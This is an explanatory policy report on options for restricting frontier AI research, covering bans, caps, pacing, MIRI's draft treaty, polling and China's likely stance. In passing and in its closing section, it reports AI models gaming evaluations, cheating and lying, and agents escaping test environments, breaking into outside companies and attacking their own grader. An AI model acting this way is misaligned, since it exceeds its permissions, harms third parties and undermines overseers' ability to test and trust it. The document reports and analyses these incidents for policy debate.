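# Restricting frontier AI research: the policy options, and how far China would go compared with other large economies

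## What it means to restrict frontier AI research

Frontier AI research is the experiments, training runs and internal testing that produce the most capable general-purpose AI models, before anyone outside the developer uses them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Few organisations can build one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten firms, and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with them, though Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts them some months behind on general benchmarks.

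The law has no settled name for frontier models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) used "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and that the two terms differ slightly in meaning. Which models count as frontier also changes, because a model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary two years later. The EU therefore defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day instead of by a fixed number, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

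Proposals to "restrict AI" can mean limiting any of four things: research and training inside the developer, release to people outside the company, transfer abroad, or use. For example, a government could let a company train a model but forbid it to sell the model to the public or send it to a foreign partner, and forbid insurers to use it to decide claims. Because these would be separate rules, a country can be strict about one and lax about the others.

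### From experiment to release

Researchers developing a new model first test changes to the design, data or training method on small models, to find out which are worth the cost of a large training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that the company spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The sample is small and the figures measure dollars rather than computing operations, but final runs took a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size. A government could restrict this early research by rationing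 chips, requiring laboratories to keep records of their experiments, or banning particular lines of work. It would struggle to check compliance with any of these measures, because a small experiment looks much like other computing.

In the main training run, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Each time the model makes mistakes, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that record the strength of the connections inside it. All the money goes towards producing these weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and modify it.

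Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this process. People count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Denain and Wu base their cost estimates on the Nvidia H800, a chip that performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, and they assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that rate. At 30 percent, 100,000 of these chips would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, this would cost between about $140 million and $280 million.

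Nobody assembles that much hardware unnoticed or by accident, which is why compute thresholds are popular. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify, although people disagree about what a law should count towards the total. At this stage a government could require notice of a large training run, require a permit for it, or limit its size.

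The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that this stage took about 1 percent of total compute; Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates from 2025 of 10 to 20 percent. They also note that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew its gains from reinforcement learning and more computing time per question, not from the much larger size observers had expected. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and code while almost certainly falling below the thresholds then under discussion. A government that monitors only the size of the main training run will miss this kind of progress. It could count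 the later training too, or restrict what developers train a model to do, such as break into computer systems.

At this stage, the developer's own staff are using the model, which Kwon and Casper (2026) call internal deployment in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They explain that, unlike the products customers see, the internal versions are often "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal system may also have access to the company's private code and permission to start training runs, so it can help build its successor. Outsiders have only rough evidence of the scale of internal use. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's registration statement, at least 73 percent of that company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and non-paying users,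 up from at least 62 percent in 2025. Rules for this stage could limit an internal system's permissions or require a person to sign off before it launches a training run.

Developers alternate between training and testing a model until it meets their specifications, and they test it for dangerous abilities before release. A government can order such tests, choose the tester, and decide whether a bad result stops the work or is only recorded. The tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

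A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an app or a programming interface, in which case it can still monitor users and withdraw the model. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and then nobody can recall the copies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, the administration is restricting release, but companies can still train models.

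The weights may also cross borders through a sale to a foreign partner, a copy in an overseas data centre, or theft. A government can put export controls on that movement, but not once a model's weights have been published, because they are then available in every country. Capabilities can also cross borders without the weights. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models to use as training data.

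### How strong a restriction can be

The law can be lenient or strict at any of these stages. The lightest measure is disclosure, which requires developers to report what they are doing but lets them continue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments for internal use every quarter. Mandatory testing is stricter, because someone has to measure the model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal proposal, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request.

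Conditions are requirements that a developer must keep meeting for the work to continue. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to file safety plans and take reasonable care against mass-casualty harm. Compulsory "kill switches" are also conditions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for them in both American parties.

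Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. A cap sets a limit, usually on training compute, that developers may not exceed even if they have a safety plan. A ban prohibits a whole category of system or activity.

One American bill combines the top three measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it remains in committee. The House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system of 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold would act as a cap during that pause. Afterwards, companies would need one licence to develop advanced models and another to deploy them, according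 to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The bill's definition is wider and includes any system able to destroy or disempower humanity.

A measure's name does not reliably show how strict it is. A licence that the authority always grants is little more than disclosure with a waiting period. A registration is formally just a filing, but it can amount to an approval when the authority is free to refuse it, as is the case in practice with China's registry for public AI services. Pacing, a term that spread in 2026, means deliberately slowing frontier research, or making each step depend on safety conditions, without a permanent ban. A government could attempt it through conditions, licences or a cap that rises over time.

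### Why research is a different target from release

The argument for restricting AI systems before release is that they can cause harm before then. In 2026 AI agents undergoing internal tests escaped their developers' test environments, and even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, now calls loss-of-control risks "very much real". (Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.) Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are sceptical of rules that target models, expect any dangerous properties to appear while a model is still in training. A rule that applies only from release would come too late to address either problem. It would also not cover the internal systems that speed up the next round of research and so affect when the next model reaches the public.

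*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". More hopefully for regulators, it also found that in most of the more than 20 legal texts it examined, a court or agency could read "deploy" broadly enough to cover a company's own use.

Regulators have difficulty seeing what AI companies do internally. Outsiders can learn about a released model without the developer's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart. Internal work produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem that results. A regulator may need to know a company's training compute and its systems' capabilities to show that the law covers the company, but it often cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. Nuclear regulators avoid the problem by placing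 inspectors inside the plant.

Some frontier research is also easier to detect than the rest. Outsiders can find the building and power supply that a run on 100,000 chips needs, but the experiments that determine whether the run succeeds can be far smaller. A law "restricting frontier research" would therefore in practice mostly restrict large training runs, while much of the work that makes those runs more efficient would stay out of view. Whether that is enough depends on how closely capability continues to track compute, and o1 is a reason to doubt that the link will stay close.

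Restricting research can conflict with legal rights, because research consists partly of papers, code and conversation. In the United States, a rule against publishing them raises First Amendment problems. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom, and the AI Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial models, though the limits of the exemption remain untested. These protections apply more strongly to some stages of research than to others. Limiting which algorithms a researcher may study or describe looks like censorship, while limiting how much electricity a data centre may use for one training run looks like industrial regulation. The research that is hardest to observe therefore generally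 has the strongest claim to legal protection.

### Three questions about China

Whether China would restrict frontier research further than other countries is three separate questions, and people often present evidence on one as evidence on another.

The Chinese state can restrict a great deal at short notice. In a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment describes how Beijing halted the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute, fined the internet company Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, some of its staff reportedly had to hand in their passports. None of these measures was meant to slow AI research. The passport restrictions, if the reports are right, were meant to keep knowledge inside the country, which makes them a control on transfer.

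Chinese rules now mainly restrict services that reach the public and the content those services produce. The best-known delay affected product launches. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, finished its rules for generative AI.

The evidence is weakest on what China would restrict in future. A state can have the power to stop a training run, have no rule against it, and still be undecided about whether it would ever stop one. Official Chinese documents have mentioned loss of control over AI since 2024, so the idea is familiar to Beijing. In the Carnegie Endowment's reading, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when the economy is weak. Both conditions have held since early 2025,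 so the pattern no longer gives a clear forecast.

### Four positions

Supporters of a ban or a cap, such as Sanders and Casar, want the law to stop the most advanced training outright, because developers may build systems that nobody can control. Advocates of pacing, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want to slow frontier research so that safeguards can keep up. In an essay that Qian quotes, however, Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. Opponents of restricting research would leave developers free to experiment and direct the law at harmful uses or specific security threats. The Trump administration takes a similar view, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. The Chinese government treats AI as powerful but governable. It pushes AI into every industry and relies on regulation, technical standards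 and state oversight to contain the risks.

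## The case for banning or capping the most advanced research

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have since signed it, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

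The sentence contains no compute limit, no enforcer and no test for when scientists agree, so people who want different things can sign it. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it more strictly, as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

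Nate Soares also signed, though Mowshowitz notes that he would have written a different statement. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has drafted a treaty to put a ban into effect. The campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI press politicians and the public for similar international limits.

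### The argument and its critics

Supporters of a ban put the case in different ways, but the reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Nobody knows a method that would make it safe.
3. A failure could be irreversible.
4. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence until there is a method that works.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's version of the case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that several companies openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at every cognitive task. They also cite independent experts whose median estimates of when AI will take over AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think AI systems could then produce far more capable successors within months or a few years.

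Their case that nobody can make such a system safe starts with the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Nobody can read them well enough to explain a particular choice, let alone adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Despite their efforts, users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users. These failures are good evidence that control over current models is imperfect, but weaker evidence that a much more capable model would try to seize power. That claim rests on an inference about how goal-directed systems would behave.

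Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-driven unemployment, cyberattacks and even new weapons. A system able to disempower humanity permanently is different because people would have no chance to recover and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The MIRI paper argues that even a 10 percent chance of this is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams'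 *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, though he considers the risk from present models low.

Critics reject different parts of this argument. Researchers who expect current methods to stall deny that superintelligence is close. Companies that hope to have AI systems do the safety research deny that a solution is out of reach, and Beijing's official view that AI is governable is consistent with that. Scher and colleagues reply that an early system may be too weak to solve the problem, and that one strong enough may already be dangerous.

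Some people doubt that failure would be irreversible and would rather build defences and adapt, as societies have done with other technologies. MIRI researchers answer that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to launch than to stop.

One can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. Advocates of pacing prefer a conditional slowdown, and others think the drawbacks of delay are too great. President Trump objects that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This is a strong objection to a ban in the United States alone, since the MIRI authors expect the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore propose a ban that binds both countries.

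### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) discussed an international body that would oversee a moratorium above a set amount of computing. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and updating the limits.

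The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate in advance. The run could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, had approved it in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 without asking permission. A separate cap of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, but governments can try to stop people from greatly improving those models.

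These limits are far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post explaining the limits noted that the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. He suspected that regulators had picked those numbers for political feasibility, and one of the post's authors agreed.

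MIRI defends the lower number mostly on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and developers can measure what a model can do only after they have trained it. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. It describes the cap as a gamble and is willing to change it. It cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

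The lower threshold would also apply to organizations much smaller than the big AI companies. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a cluster of that size as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. An American university that trained one model on such a cluster for two weeks would need a Chinese inspector to sign off on it.

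A cap on training would be ineffective if nobody knew where the chips were, because 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would therefore have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Each country would also update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property and could still run existing models.

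The 16-chip threshold would make secret violations slow, since a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It also makes the deadline look optimistic, because under the paper's timetable governments would not finish registering clusters that small until the second year.

Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips could normally be sold between member countries but not to outsiders, and factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the data centres, monitors would use inspections, cameras and power measurements to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the technical body could also limit those connections. If the body still could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have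 to switch the cluster off.

The draft has fewer controls on what existing models do. As of August 2025, the authors thought those models could not obviously contribute much to building superintelligence, so monitors could concentrate on training. They warn that once a model can automate AI research, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens this part of the design.

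A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection on its own soil or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence services, on whistleblowers (who could claim asylum abroad) and on the threat of retaliation. It is unclear whether these would be enough for Washington and Beijing to trust each other.

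Countries would normally respond to violators, whether members or not, first with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could, without a vote, sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. It would have to state publicly its target and when it would stop, and the Council would review the action. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Abecassis, one of the paper's lead authors, has since described the arrangement as a defensive military coalition. It is hard to imagine either nuclear power keeping that promise after a strike on its own territory.

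The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first, and it could still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence. The proposal suggests that the halt might last decades, and that it should be lifted once alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence.

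People at MIRI disagree about how to reach a halt. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda, similarly favours building the legal and technical means to stop (an "Off Switch") before a coordinated halt. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting small. They argue that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

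### Why the draft also restricts research methods

A cap on training runs would lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in a week.

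Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters at the same pace. It would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and below two after two years. After three years it would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to start checking home computers. MIRI adds in its later explanation that newer data suggest an even faster trend.

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

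The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for spreading a training run across many sites, or for evading the thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which would be illegal. Nobody in a member country could fund, host, publish or teach the illegal ones. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

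The obvious objection is that a ban or cap would give governments intrusive control over science. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations. A footnote in the paper raises the possibility of treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. By the paper's estimate, the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Many of the ideas are also already public, and a technique that fits in a ten-page paper is harder to control than uranium.

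Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that AI capability grows through both compute and methods, so progress could continue if only one were limited. Their precedents include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of how the hydrogen bomb works.

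For anyone who accepts the agreement's goal, the arithmetic is the best reply. Without limits on methods, governments would have to either abandon the cap or monitor ordinary people's computers, which is a worse intrusion. The authors' answer to the charge of authoritarianism is less convincing. They argue that the current race is more dangerous to freedom, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. But the main argument for the ban is that developers are not on track to build a superintelligence that obeys anyone.

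Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on MIRI's explanation, is that if superintelligence turned out to need only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, no inspector could enforce a cap that low. The research limits are meant to stop anyone from discovering a method that efficient, but they would not help if existing methods were already good enough.

### Polling on a ban

Three days before its statement, the Future of Life Institute published its own survey of American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That is a generous reading of the survey, since he seems to have counted everyone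 except the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible.

Several pollsters asked about the subject again in September and October 2026, when AI agents had escaped their developers' control and researchers were publicly warning of extinction. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports one by YouGov.

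| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, own survey | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025; 2,000 US adults | Developing superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Published Sept 2026; over 1,300 likely US voters | Pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
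| Public First for Politico, reported by The Blaze | 13–15 Sept 2026; 2,064 US adults | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026; 2,051 US adults | How to proceed with AI | Slow down; very few want to stop completely |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times | Published Oct 2026; US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

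Later in October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported another study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Public support for a ban depends heavily on how the question is worded. About two-thirds of respondents support a ban when the question ties it to proof of safety or combines it with a pause until new rules exist. Fewer than half choose a pause when the alternative is to continue, and hardly anyone wants to stop AI altogether. Even in the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 17 percent would permanently rule out human-expert-level AI.

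Party differences are moderate. In the Data for Progress poll, 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill. In the Politico survey, 58 percent of respondents on the left and 44 percent on the right favoured a pause.

Most respondents in the CBS poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. That view is hard to reconcile with a unilateral ban, but less so with a treaty that would stop both countries. The questions, as reported, covered only the goal and did not mention Chinese inspectors in American laboratories, limits on what scientists may publish, or air strikes on data centres, so the poll is a poor measure of support for MIRI's draft.

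## The case for slowing research until safety conditions are met

Many people who build frontier models want to keep building them, but more slowly, and only while safety work keeps up. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. The signatories urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces new AI systems.

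The signatories wanted a way to slow down to be available in case it became necessary. They did not specify the method or ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that progress may eventually be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

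By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the slowdown to begin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

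Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as an employee. The evaluators could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and inspect its training processes as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expects to need government help with this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

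Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In November, Amodei outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, a company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block its training, internal use or sale. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.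 The power to block training makes this close to a licensing system, except that work would normally go ahead unless the government objected.

The speed limit is the most unusual element. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more advanced ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work.

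If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's present rule is a light restriction, since a large training run already takes weeks or months. The exemption could weaken it further, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

### Safety cases and capability limits

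In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

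Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, keep tamper-proof records of its actions, and monitor it live with a system that pauses the training run before the model does harm. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

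OpenAI filled part of that gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's own staff conduct the reviews, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Aviation safety cases normally go to an outside regulator who can reject them, and OpenAI has not yet reproduced that outside check.

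On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

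OpenAI favours using perplexity, combined with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A legislator might prefer this to a compute threshold because it measures what training achieved rather than how much computing it took.

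It is a poor basis for a law at present. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Those gains made o1 a surprise in 2024. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

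### A modest request to Washington and Beijing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, addressed its proposal to two governments. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before talks planned for that September, recommends five results to aim for:

- an emergency channel for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
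- a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace development
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control
- a statement by both presidents on loss of control

The think tank wants the American and Chinese governments to have the option of slowing down if human control begins to fail, but neither would have to accept a pause. It also argues that they can talk without trusting each other, because the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power and an uncontrolled American AI system could threaten its rule.

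The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but neither government has adopted pacing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI.

### How this differs from a ban

MIRI's draft treaty would keep large training runs illegal, perhaps for decades, whereas pacing would allow a run once the developer meets the safety conditions. None of the pacing proposals sets a fixed ceiling on compute or outlaws whole fields of research.

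Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could do so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be made safe or how he would find out he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound every country.

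That answer would help, because a halt by everyone would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. Someone who thinks current methods can produce a safe superintelligence would still have reason to prefer pacing. Someone who thinks they can't would expect strict conditions to amount to a ban, because no developer could meet them, and lenient conditions to be dangerous. Representative Casar takes the second view. Common Dreams reports that he answered Amodei's November essay with "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

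### Agents that reached real systems

Advocates of pacing rely heavily on incidents at AI companies in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, and Amodei says they also tried to break into the system that graded them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside sites.

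Both companies strengthened their safeguards, but in September an OpenAI research model still gained limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

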